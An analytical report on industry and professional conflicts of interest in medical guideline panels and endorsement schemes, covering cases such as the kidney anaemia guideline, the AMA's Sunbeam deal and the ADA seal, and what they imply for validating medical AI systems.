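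Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined 16 publications in which panels had changed the definitions of 14 common conditions in the United States. Ten of the changes widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels created a stage before the disease, such as "pre-hypertension" for people with slightly raised blood pressure. Others lowered a threshold or adopted tests that detect the condition earlier. None of the panels rigorously assessed the possible harms of a wider definition, such as unnecessary treatment. On the 14 panels that disclosed their interests, an average of 75% of members had ties to industry, and 12 of these panels had a chair with such ties.

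Moynihan and colleagues warn against inferring that the ties caused the changes, because they had no comparison group of panels without ties. Their data also do not show that panels with a larger share of conflicted members widened definitions more often. Of the 12 panels whose members disclosed ties to several companies, the three with the smallest share (those on rheumatoid arthritis, attention deficit disorder and Alzheimer's disease) all widened the definition, while the two with the largest, 96% and 100%, made changes whose effect was unclear. A wider definition can also help patients. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* gives the example of people who learn early that they have high blood pressure and change how they live.

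The finding about harms is firmer, and it bears directly on AI. Anyone who validates a medical chatbot has to decide what counts as a failure. A panel might count only replies that would probably injure someone, or it might also count replies that omit a warning, sound too certain or don't suggest seeing a doctor. The same chatbot could have several times as many failures under the broader definition.

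Drug companies gain from a wide definition of disease, but an AI developer would gain from a narrow definition of failure. Doctors who worry about losing work to a chatbot might prefer a wide one. The panels in Moynihan and colleagues' study had good arguments for many of their changes, and a validator would have good arguments for its definition too. It should therefore have to publish how each possible definition would affect the results before choosing one.

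### The kidney anaemia guideline

Healthy kidneys produce a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Many people with chronic kidney disease lack it and become anaemic. The usual treatment is a synthetic substitute, such as Amgen's Epogen or Aranesp. Doctors adjust the dose to reach a target level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so a higher target means more sales. GeriPal, a blog by physicians, reports that Amgen sold $4.56 billion worth of the two drugs in the United States in 2005.

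The National Kidney Foundation, a non-profit that sponsors guidelines, published new advice on anaemia in 2006. According to the National Academies' committee, 14 of the 16 people on the working group had received fees or research funds from at least one company that the advice could affect. The chair and co-chair had ties to the guideline's principal funder, and the group recommended raising the dose of that company's drug. *Treatment of Anemia Questioned*, a news report from the time, described the advice as more aggressive than the FDA's.

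By coincidence, research published at the same time found that patients did worse under the approach the guideline recommended. The study's lead investigator had allegedly told the working group that the study had stopped early and advised them to wait for the results, but the group went ahead with the guideline.

The foundation's advisers had already defended its methods during a dispute over an earlier guideline on bone disease. Levin, an adviser, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Strengthening Bones, Raising Questions* that doctors want to know what experts think and that this is "better than just guessing". Shaul Massry, who chaired the bone panel, said no member had been influenced and he had told everyone to be objective and fair. The foundation also circulated that guideline widely among kidney specialists before publishing it. Levin also contributed to *Appraisal of evidence and control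 of bias in the kidney disease outcomes* (Van Wyck, Eckardt and colleagues, 2007), an article on how the guideline programme controlled bias.

The working group on anaemia could add that a panel has to rely on published research and cannot hold back advice whenever someone mentions unfinished work. Some patients may also have benefited from higher haemoglobin, as GeriPal concedes. Both are fair points about the recommendation itself, but neither explains why the group could not wait for a study that had already stopped, when the investigator had warned them and a delay would have done little harm. It is impossible to know whether a panel without ties would have waited.

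The foundation at least acted quickly afterwards. *Treatment of Anemia Questioned* reported that the panel would probably meet within a couple of months and might issue new draft advice a few weeks later, far faster than the European cardiologists had acted on beta-blockers. The foundation also changed its rules so that panels would discuss their members' financial interests, a compliance officer would monitor the work, and no single company could pay for a guideline. Sharing the cost among several companies makes sense if their interests are opposed, but it would do much less if they all sold the same type of drug, because they would all gain from a higher target.

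Other kidney specialists took a stricter view of industry funding. KDIGO, an international group that co-ordinates kidney guidelines, acknowledged questions about companies funding advice on their own products in its *Anemia CPG Coordination Brief Description and Agenda*. In a talk for the group, Berns (2007) proposed that industry should have no influence on the evidence review or the guideline, and that professional societies should pay instead.

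KDIGO published its own guideline in 2012. Moynihan and colleagues found that 15 of its 17 panellists had ties to industry, including 13 with ties to Amgen. Yet this was the only panel in their study that narrowed its definition. It brought the threshold for anaemia into line with the World Health Organization's, which reduced the number of people classed as ill, even though it worked in the same field as the earlier panel and had ties to the same company.

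### The Surviving Sepsis Campaign

The anaemia guideline raises the question of whether money affected the panel's judgement. For sepsis, critics argued that Eli Lilly, the maker of the severe sepsis drug Xigris, had helped create the demand for a guideline.

The National Academies' committee summarises the allegations, which Eichacker and colleagues published in 2006. Eichacker's group cited a marketing document that set out the drug company's plan. The company would raise awareness of rationing in healthcare and then of sepsis, and market the drug to doctors and the medical press. A grant would pay for a task force on rationing in intensive care. Finally, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign would draw attention to sepsis and build momentum towards treatment guidelines. The Infectious Diseases Society of America refused to endorse the resulting guidelines, citing how they were developed, a poor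 system for rating the evidence, and the company's sponsorship.

The campaign has a reasonable defence. A marketing plan records what a company hoped to achieve, and the doctors who wrote the guidelines may not have known about it or may have disagreed with it. Sepsis is deadly, and attention to it could help even patients who never received Xigris. The National Academies' committee also accepts that some guidelines would not exist without industry money. For a later revision, the 24 authors reported no industry funding for their meetings, although only seven said they had no potential conflicts.

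But the problem remains that the company had a say in which subject received attention. A guideline could be accurate in every sentence and still serve mainly to sell a drug. An AI developer could do much the same by paying for a campaign about long waits to see a doctor, then for a task force on the shortage of doctors, and then for a society's guidance on how chatbots can fill the gap. Checking the guidance for errors would not reveal how the subject had been chosen. The sepsis case does offer one encouraging precedent, because a specialty society examined how its colleagues had worked and declined to endorse the result.

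### Do the best experts have to have ties?

People who defend conflicted panels usually argue in general terms that companies need capable doctors to run their trials, so the doctors who know most about a new drug have often worked for its maker, and a panel that excludes them will know less. The Dutch health inspectorate concluded that companies support virtually all opinion leaders and that potential conflicts are therefore "unavoidable". The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a research centre that set up a task force on the FDA's committees, reports similar concerns from people inside and outside the agency.

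The best evidence for this view comes from Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, who studied what happened after the US Congress in effect excluded conflicted members from the FDA's drug committees. The average expertise of members fell sharply, and votes for approval rose. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their conflicts did. Under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, having one was weakly associated with voting for approval, but under a broader definition the association was negative. The drugs under review may have changed over the same period, so exclusion may not have caused the rise in votes for approval, but the loss of expertise is a real drawback.

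A panel can also be poor even when its members have few ties. PharmaVoice reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed only one conflict among new appointees to its vaccine committee under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Critics accuse some new FDA advisers of holding fringe scientific views and not following transparency rules.

The argument is still weaker than it sounds, because a panel can question a conflicted expert and then vote without that person, as the Japanese gout panel did. The American Society of Hematology found enough people without conflicts to fill a panel on a rare blood disorder, even though there were presumably fairly few specialists to choose from. Experts are also poor judges of their own independence. In a 2002 survey cited by the National Academies' committee, 7% of guideline authors thought ties to companies had influenced their own recommendations,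 but 19% thought such ties had influenced their co-authors'.

A professional body would have less excuse for conflicts of interest when validating AI than when writing clinical guidelines. The specialist who knows a new kidney drug best may well have tested it for the manufacturer, but a kidney specialist can recognise dangerous advice about dialysis without having worked for an AI company. A panel could consult people who have worked for developers, since they may know more about how models fail and how to design a test. The doctors who grade the answers could come from the rest of the profession, most of whom have never worked for an AI company.

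## What biases remain when no company is paying?

A professional society could exclude everyone with ties to a company and still have a panel of specialists who have published opinions on the subject and earn their living from the care they are judging. Researchers know less about these biases than about payments, partly because nobody keeps a database of them. These biases may matter more for AI than for drugs, since a new drug gives doctors something to prescribe, while a chatbot may take over part of their job.

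### Judging one's own research

In *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*, J. Henry Brems and colleagues checked the earlier work of each author on 39 guidelines that societies of heart and lung specialists published in 2018 and 2019. They counted an author as conflicted if he or she had written a study that the guideline reviewed, an editorial that took a side on one of its recommendations, or an earlier guideline on the same subject.

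Of the 737 authors, 473 (64%) had at least one such conflict. In the median cardiology guideline, 84% of authors had a conflict, compared with 57% in the median lung guideline. Of the 36 guidelines that named a chair, 34 had a chair or co-chair with a conflict.

These criteria measure expertise as well as bias. A cardiologist who has run a trial of a drug knows things about it that the published paper leaves out, and someone with no conflict under this definition may never have worked on the subject. The typical panel had 19 authors, and a cardiology panel of that size would have about three people left if it excluded everyone with an intellectual conflict. A panel could instead ask members to abstain from votes that depend on their own studies, but none of the 39 guidelines reported a recusal for an intellectual conflict.

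Nobody knows how much these conflicts change recommendations. Brems and colleagues point out that company money probably pushes a panellist towards a product, while a panellist's own research could push either way. They also found that in the median guideline, 20% of authors had written an editorial supporting one of its recommendations and none had written one opposing it. That could mean societies choose panellists who already agree, or that the recommendations were sensible and most experts had already said so.

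A dispute over blood pressure shows how hard it is to tell whether intellectual conflicts have biased a guideline. In 2017 the American heart organisations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, and the main American society of family doctors refused to endorse the guideline, largely because of such conflicts. Paul Whelton, who chaired the panel, had also chaired the steering committee of SPRINT, the main trial supporting lower targets. The family doctors had good reason to object to his holding both roles. But later trials in China also found that lower targets prevented heart attacks and strokes, so Whelton may well have been right about the evidence.

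The lung societies handled the problem better than the cardiologists. All 25 of their guidelines used GRADE, and 19 had a methodologist, an expert in reviewing evidence, among the authors. None of the 14 cardiology guidelines used GRADE or included a methodologist. Of the methodologists, 14% had an intellectual conflict, compared with 71% of the specialists.

Doctors who grade AI systems could have the same kind of conflict. If a chatbot contradicts a guideline, the people who wrote the guideline are the obvious experts to consult, but they also have the most to lose if the chatbot is right.

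### Radiologists and mammograms

Replacing one specialist with another can remove an intellectual conflict, but not professional self-interest, which all members of a specialty share. Susan Norris and colleagues looked for signs of this self-interest in *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening mammography* (2012), comparing 12 guidelines on whether women aged 40 to 49 at average risk should have routine mammograms. Eight recommended routine screening and four did not.

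Five of the eight panels that recommended routine screening included a radiologist, and none of the other four did. With only 12 guidelines, this could be chance. If a radiologist's presence were unrelated to the advice, all five panels with one would still favour screening about 7% of the time. The difference was clearer for primary care doctors, who made up 38% of the authors on panels that recommended routine screening and 90% on panels that did not. Panels were also more likely to favour screening when their lead author had recently published more on the diagnosis and treatment of breast disease.

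Radiologists earn money from reading mammograms, but income is only one possible reason they and family doctors might disagree about screening. A radiologist sees the small cancers that screening finds, while a family doctor sees more of the women who go through weeks of worry and a biopsy and turn out not to have cancer. Each could give honest advice based on experience and still reach a different conclusion. The societies that chose the panels may also have had a view before they appointed anyone.

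The radiologists' interest did not make them wrong, either. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a government-backed panel made up largely of primary care experts, advised against routine screening for women in their forties. In 2024 it recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40. The American College of Radiology still recommends one every year, which means about twice as many scans.

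### Should societies write guidelines at all?

In *Professional Societies Should Abstain From Authorship of Guidelines and Disease Definition Statements* (2018), John Ioannidis argued that specialists gain from guidelines even if no company pays them. A wider definition of a disease, for example, brings work to a society's members as well as customers to drug companies. Guidelines also bring their writers citations and influence, and draw attention to the society's journals and conferences. Ioannidis would give the writing to people with no stake in the field, such as methodologists and patients, and have specialists advise them.

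The findings on methodologists support Ioannidis, and so do the higher quality scores of government-led guidelines. One objection is that a panel without specialists would make mistakes that any specialist would notice. The FDA's committees lost a good deal of expertise after Congress restricted members with conflicts, although those rules concerned financial ties. Another objection is that doctors may ignore advice from people who have never treated the disease, so a less biased guideline would help fewer patients. Cost is a third objection, since volunteers do much of the work for societies and somebody else would have to pay for it.

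These replies justify keeping specialists involved, but they don't show that a specialty society should have the final say. The American College of Chest Physicians has compromised by giving methodologists a larger role in its guidelines. Ioannidis's argument is stronger for AI validation, because a cardiology society's members may gain some extra work if it overrates a drug, but could lose much of their existing work if it approves an AI cardiologist.

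### When the product competes with the members

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two others. They argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI working alone to do such tasks better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

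Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites three comparisons of AI with doctors or ordinary care. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, although the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. That trial measured outcomes in real patients, but adjusting insulin is a much narrower task than running a clinic.

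The essay claims, more radically, that a supervising doctor can make a good system worse. It cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI at the task and did harm when the AI was better. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects four of its ten mistakes but overrules nine of its 90 correct answers would reduce the total to 85. The doctor might still be worth having if those four mistakes would have killed someone and the nine wrong changes did little damage. A validator would have to measure both the harm the doctor prevents and the harm the doctor causes, rather than assume that a doctor must always be in charge.

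The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, criticised the essay because some of the studies it relied on were simulations, not blinded experiments. This is fair, and the essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Whyte also told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". That objection is harder to test, because no result will persuade an organisation that defines medicine as something software cannot do.

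The essay's writers also have a stake in AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI healthcare company run by his co-author, Neal Khosla. Robert Wachter, a doctor whose book the essay disputes, offers a more moderate view in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). He agrees that AI will eventually be able to make sense of a messy real case, but thinks the essay neglects what else doctors give their patients and how long patients will keep wanting it.

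The argument became political on 29 September, at a Washington summit that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to sponsor. In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, Littrell (2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said there that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." He said a patient's record may run to a thousand pages, which a doctor with six minutes cannot read. Kennedy also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now considers it malpractice for doctors to diagnose or prescribe without consulting AI. Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's sales to government, made much the same claim from the stage.

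The next day, the AMA and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians, internists and surgeons responded without naming anyone. They said that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust." They argued that doctors assess patients in context and take responsibility for the care they give. The title of the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) uses the AMA's preferred term for AI, "augmented intelligence", which implies that the software assists a doctor.

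The societies had good reasons to object on patients' behalf. A company that calls it malpractice not to use its product is advertising, and its legal claim is doubtful. Richard Anderson, who chairs a large malpractice insurer, said on a Medical Economics podcast in February that following AI is the greater legal danger. If a doctor departs from the standard of care on a system's advice and the patient is harmed, the doctor is at fault. Patients may also be worse off when no doctor knows them. Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association predicts in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that replacing doctors' decisions with autonomous AI would break down the relationship between doctors and patients.

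But the societies were also defending their members' work. In the same week, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States, according to *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026). Doctors' organisations object mainly to AI that works without doctors. Doctors do not object to AI as such, since 81% of those in an AMA survey this year used it at work.

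The AMA's policies make it hard to separate the two motives. In June 2026, its delegates ruled out AI as an autonomous decision-maker. At the same meeting, the AMA committed to working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validating AI that supports clinical decisions. An AMA framework from October sounds more open. Bruce (2026) reported for Becker's that it requires AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. A month later, though, the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

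A professional society could show that it puts patients first by saying in advance what evidence would persuade it to let a system work alone. It could also demand equally good evidence that supervision by doctors is safe, instead of assuming it. Emanuel and Khosla's side should accept the same terms, including trials with real patients in which autonomous AI might perform worse.

### The teeth-whitening case

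American antitrust law limits how far a profession can go to protect its market. It forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade, and dentists in private practice are competitors. But a state may replace competition with regulation, and a body that carries out the state's policy can be immune from antitrust claims.

In the early 2000s, salons and mall kiosks in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, a state agency on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. From 2006 the Board sent at least 47 letters telling the businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry,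 but the businesses stopped.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against the Board. It held that a state board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune from federal antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must come from outside the market, review the substance of a decision as well as its procedure, and have the power to veto or change it. The dissenting justices objected that the Board was plainly a state agency, and that states had let doctors and dentists regulate their own professions for more than a century.

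State medical boards, where doctors usually hold most of the seats, could face the same problem with AI. If such a board ordered a developer to stop practising medicine without a licence, and no state official had reviewed the order, it would be in much the same position as the dentists. The boards may well have to take a position on AI, because the FDA suggested in August that it might assess devices built on generative AI in a similar way to doctors.

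The ruling does not stop a profession from asking legislators for the same protection. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together, and a statute is the state's own act. A resolution put to the AMA (2026), for example, called for model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against letting the national federation of medical boards open the way to independent licences for AI.

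A specialty society is a private body, so it has no state immunity from antitrust law. It could probably refuse to certify a chatbot if it had honest evidence that the product was unsafe. Organising its members to boycott the product would be far riskier. The American Medical Association (AMA) declared it unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors, and in 1987 a federal judge ruled in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* that this was an illegal boycott. She accepted that the AMA had a genuine concern about unscientific treatment, but found it had not shown that it needed to restrict competition so much to address that concern. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1990.

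Taking validation away from the professions would also have drawbacks. Chinmayi Sharma, who proposes licensing AI engineers as a profession, lists anticompetitive practices among the risks. But she notes that even the harshest critics of professional self-regulation accept that it is needed for highly expert services that customers cannot easily evaluate. Medical AI fits that description, which is a good argument for having someone outside the profession review a society's verdicts.

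### Two vaccine schedules

State supervision helps only if the state is less biased than the profession, and the dispute over childhood vaccines gives reason to doubt that it always is. From 1995, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics issued essentially the same vaccine schedule, so a developer could follow either and give parents the same advice.

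In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee of outside experts that advised the CDC on vaccines, and appointed his own. In August the Academy published a schedule that differed from the government's, most visibly by recommending Covid-19 vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating every child against to 11, from 17, without a vote by even the new committee. The Academy continued to recommend the vaccines that the CDC no longer advised for every child, including those against rotavirus, hepatitis B and flu. In March a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the January changes in a preliminary ruling in a case that the Academy and other medical groups had brought.

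An AI company that automatically followed the CDC would have changed its system's answers in January and changed them back in March, although the evidence on the vaccines stayed the same. The CDC has also changed its factual claims. In November 2025 it rewrote a web page that had said vaccines do not cause autism, and the new version called that claim not evidence-based. Large studies in several countries have found no link, so a system that deferred to the new page would have misled parents.

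Officials argued that the shorter schedule was closer to those of other rich countries, such as Denmark, and that it might restore public trust. Britain, for example, gives most babies their first hepatitis B vaccine at eight weeks rather than at birth. But a country can safely wait only if it reliably finds the mothers who carry the virus. American care is more fragmented than British or Danish care, so a schedule that is sensible in Britain may be wrong for the United States.

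The government can also put pressure on a society that disagrees with it. In December 2025 Kennedy's department ended seven grants to the Academy, worth about $12 million, and the following month a judge ordered it to restore the money. The Texas attorney general's investigation came later, and Connecticut's attorney general had investigated another society's Lyme disease guideline nearly 20 years earlier. A society that replaces company money with public money, as is often suggested, can become dependent on politicians.

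Even so, a developer need not always follow the societies. In a November 2025 statement (YubaNet, 2025), the AMA and the Academy rejected descriptions of their approach to gender-affirming care as "negligent or ideologically driven". Yet systematic reviews for the Cass Review, an independent inquiry in England, had found only weak evidence for giving puberty blockers to adolescents with gender dysphoria, and the National Health Service had stopped prescribing them routinely. An AI system that deferred to the American societies would have given a more confident answer than those reviews supported.

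An AI company would do better to judge an authority's advice subject by subject than to choose one authority for everything. It could check whether the authority has published a review of the evidence, whether any change in its advice follows from new research, and whether experts in other countries agree. For most of the childhood vaccine schedule, these checks would favour the Academy's advice over the CDC's January version. When a real disagreement remains, the company's AI should tell a parent who recommends what and why, without presenting a well-tested fact as one opinion among several.

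OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer one authority. It sells to the federal government and helped sponsor the summit at which Kennedy praised AI, so it might find it awkward to contradict his department on vaccines. A developer could make such a preference easier to detect by publishing which authorities its system follows on each disputed subject and why, and by recording every change.

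## What happens when professional bodies endorse products or sell to AI companies?

A clinical guideline usually recommends a kind of treatment, which several companies may sell. An endorsement names one company's product, which gives the company more to gain and more reason to pay. American professional bodies have endorsed products for more than a century, and the results have depended heavily on how they charged for endorsements. Some now also license their guidelines to AI companies, which would complicate matters if they were later asked to judge those companies' systems.

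### The AMA's drug council

In the early 1900s, many companies sold medicines to American doctors without revealing what was in them. The AMA created its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905 to examine these products. Simmons (1905), who edited the association's journal, *JAMA*, explained in *Letter from Chicago* that the Council technically advised on advertising in the journal. In practice, it would examine medicines whether or not anyone wanted to advertise them.

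The Council published an annual book of the products it accepted. Under the conditions set out in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919), a company had to declare what its product contained and make no untrue or grossly exaggerated claims, and the product had to show some promise of working. That last condition was undemanding, but the AMA's own laboratory also checked the ingredients, which was very useful when formulas were secret. The AMA printed the Council's reports in *JAMA* and collected them in a book, *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, so doctors could see more than a list of names.

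*JAMA* refused to advertise products that did not meet the standard. Fishbein stressed in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that no manufacturer could pay "one cent" towards the examination of its product. The AMA paid for the examinations out of income from its publications, chiefly *JAMA*. No company could buy a verdict directly, but the AMA could sell advertising only for products it accepted, so it lost a possible advertiser each time it refused one.

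The Council's early critics mostly objected to its power. The AMA had asked other medical journals to refuse advertisements for unapproved products too, a request that *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) called "gratuitous and unreasonable". *Selections and Abstracts*, which defended a surgical journal that carried such advertisements, argued that treating the Council's approval as the test of honesty would hold back progress in treatment. Journals that depended on advertising had an obvious interest in making these objections, but it was reasonable to worry about one private body deciding which drugs doctors could read about. *After All, What?!* (1910) was more pointed, alleging that manufacturers had learned it was good for business to "stand in" with the AMA.

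Later events gave that accusation some support. Drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's expenses after Morris Fishbein took over *JAMA* in 1924, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. The AMA's Committee on Foods, a sister body of the Council, required makers of infant formula to advertise only to doctors. That rule can be defended as a way to have parents choose formula with a doctor's help, but it also led manufacturers to advertise in *JAMA*, where formula became one of the most advertised products. *JAMA* ran cigarette advertisements until 1954, some with claims of reduced health risks.

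The AMA stopped awarding its seal in 1955, probably for several reasons. A 1938 law had strengthened federal control of drugs, and Fishbein had written before it passed that such a law might give consumers the protection they needed. New drugs were also arriving faster than a committee could easily examine them. And the seal limited how many companies could advertise in *JAMA*. By 1963 the AMA was earning $10.1 million a year from advertising and was the world's largest publisher of prescription drug advertisements, according to Ruge's *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*. That fits the suspicion that the AMA gave up the seal for money, but its income would probably have risen anyway because companies had many more drugs to promote.

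After the seal ended, hardly anyone with authority checked drug advertisements aimed at doctors for about seven years. Until 1962 the FDA could regulate drug labels but not advertisements in journals. The Federal Trade Commission had little power over advertisements aimed at doctors, because the law assumed that doctors could judge the claims themselves. The same could happen with AI if regulators came to rely on a society's certificate and the society then lost interest.

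The AMA continued to evaluate drugs through a Council on Drugs until it abolished that too in 1972. Science for the People's *M.D.s in the Drug Industry's Pocket* (1976) quotes the council's former chairman, who said the council had marked some profitable drugs "not recommended" in a draft of its reference book. By his account, the AMA disliked the phrase, wanted drug companies to assess the book, and dissolved the council when its members refused. The book came out without that advice. Student activists who opposed the drug industry wrote this account, and it includes only the chairman's side. They also report that drug advertising supplied 26% of the AMA's income in 1973. If the chairman was right, the AMA got rid of council members for doing their job properly, and no recusal rule would have prevented that.

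### Sunbeam

In August 1997 the American Medical Association (AMA) agreed to let Sunbeam, an appliance maker, put the AMA's name and logo on home health products such as thermometers, blood pressure monitors and vaporisers. The AMA would receive a percentage of sales. The deal was exclusive for five years, so the AMA presumably could not have endorsed another company's thermometer during that time, even if it was better.

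Consumer advocates and some of the AMA's own members attacked the arrangement. About a week after announcing it, the AMA's leaders called their decision "an error" and apologised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam*. They offered to put health leaflets in the packages instead, and to take only enough money to cover the cost. A spokesman said the original income would have gone to health education, but admitted the public had seen "ambiguity about our motives". Spending the income on health education would not have removed the conflict of interest, because the AMA would still have earned more with every thermometer its logo helped to sell.

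Sunbeam sued in September to make the AMA honour the contract (CNN's *Sunbeam sues AMA*, 1997). The AMA settled the following summer for $7.9 million in damages and $2 million in expenses. California Healthline reported that the AMA's operating loss for all of 1997 was $1.7 million. The AMA's delegates also adopted 12 principles meant to prevent a similar deal.

A society that certified an AI system could face the same cost if it later withdrew its endorsement. Unless the contract let it do so without paying damages, it would have a strong reason to keep endorsing a product it no longer trusted.

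### The dentists' seal

The American Dental Association has run its Seal of Acceptance since 1931, and more than 400 products have earned it, including toothpastes, toothbrushes and sugarless gum. According to ADA News' *What to know about ADA Seal*, a company submits laboratory or clinical studies, a list of ingredients and evidence about its factory. Members of the association's Council on Scientific Affairs then compare the product with published requirements for its category, and can ask for more tests or have the association run them. They also check the other claims on the package.

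The manufacturer pays for the studies, but an independent laboratory must carry them out, according to Dimensions of Dental Hygiene's *The ADA Seal of Acceptance*. The company can therefore pick a laboratory that wants its business again. The association now has a scheme to connect manufacturers with research sites it has found qualified, and has invited dental schools to join, "particularly those with a background in working with industry" (*ADA Invites Dental Schools to Become Testing Sites for Potential SEAL Products*). Vetting the sites should improve the data, but the sites would still depend on the manufacturers for work.

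The American Dental Association's *ADA Seal of Acceptance* lists a fee of $20,000 for a product or family of products. The company has to pay before the review starts, so the association gets the same amount whether or not it approves the product. In 2016, according to Marketplace's *What does it take to earn the American Dental Association Seal* (2022), companies paid $14,500 for the evaluation and another $3,500 a year if the product passed. Over a seal's five-year term, that came to $32,000, more than half of which depended on approval. A flat fee in advance is clearly better, though the association still has some reason to please companies that might renew or submit other products.

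The association also has a stake in the seal's popularity. It advertises the seal to manufacturers as "independent, third-party validation" that helps products stand out in a competitive market (*Stand out in the oral care market*), and it offers them marketing support. The chair of its scientific council has cited surveys in which consumers were 60% more likely to buy a product with the seal. This pitch works only while people trust the seal, which gives the association a reason to keep its standards up. But the association says that not every applicant passes, and its public list includes only those products that did, so nobody can tell from the list how many fail.

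The seal is useful because the FDA treats many dental products as cosmetics and does not assess whether they prevent disease. A toothpaste is also easier to validate than a chatbot, because a laboratory can test its few claims and dentists lose little work if it is good. A manufacturer that changes the composition must send new data before selling the new version with the seal. An AI developer may change its model several times a year, so the same rule would require constant testing or leave the seal lapsed most of the time.

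### What societies and OpenEvidence exchange

OpenEvidence is an American company whose AI system answers doctors' questions with citations to medical research. According to a 2025 talk by its chief medical officer, summarised in CMSS's *OpenEvidence* (2025), more than 400,000 American physicians used the system and asked it 17 million questions a month, or about 40 each. The company says doctors use it for "high-stakes clinical decisions", but in a disclaimer on its website it calls the system an "experimental technology demonstrator" that does not provide medical advice.

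OpenEvidence is free for doctors because advertisers cover the costs. The company promises an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers, and bans tobacco advertising, which *JAMA* once accepted. But its policy, which it can change at any time, permits "contextual advertising". This usually means choosing advertisements to match what someone is reading. If OpenEvidence sells such advertisements, its advertising system must use some information about the doctor's question, even if no advertiser can alter the answer.

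Societies mainly supply content. Eyewire reports that the American Academy of Ophthalmology has licensed its guidelines and its assessments of eye technology to OpenEvidence, and receives summaries of the topics eye doctors ask about most. The Academy's chief executive, Stephen McLeod, said the company's work was "at a level that sets the bar for all". The American College of Cardiology (2025) announced a broader partnership, in which it will supply content and work with OpenEvidence to convene a group of heart specialists to study what clinicians ask and where their knowledge falls short. The two also plan a podcast, and OpenEvidence will help run a technology area at the College's annual meeting.

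The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main society for American cancer doctors, licenses its guidelines to OpenEvidence and at least one competitor. The medical director of Doximity, which has its own AI system for clinicians, announced a similar agreement in *ASCO Guidelines Coming to Doximity Ask* (Blau, 2026). He explained its value to the company: "AI technology is quickly becoming a commodity, but medical trust is not." ASCO also worked with Google Cloud (2025) on an assistant for its members that uses Google's Gemini models and answers only from ASCO's guidelines.

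| Deal | What the company gets | What the society gets | Missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology and OpenEvidence | Content, a presence at the annual meeting, publicity | Insight into clinicians' questions, joint educational material | Any payment, and who pays for the joint work |
| Ophthalmology and OpenEvidence | Guidelines, technology assessments, public praise | Summaries of usage, wider access to its guidance | The licence fee and how long the deal lasts |
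| ASCO and OpenEvidence | Guidelines, figures and flowcharts | Links to its website from the answers | The fee, and the results of the company's accuracy check |
| ASCO and Doximity | Guidelines, a claim to medical trust | Wider access to its guidance | Any payment or other terms |
| ASCO and Google Cloud | A prominent medical customer | An assistant for its members | Who paid whom, and how much |
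| Ear, nose and throat academy and OpenEvidence | Experts' help with a new method, publicity | Alerts about recommendations to review | Any payment, and how often the alerts are wrong |

Outsiders can't judge how serious these conflicts are without knowing how much money was paid. To use invented figures, a licence worth $50,000 a year would hardly matter to a society with a budget of $100 million, while one worth $5 million might pay for a whole department. In Google's case, ASCO may even have been the paying customer. Google probably also falls outside the societies' code on dealings with companies.

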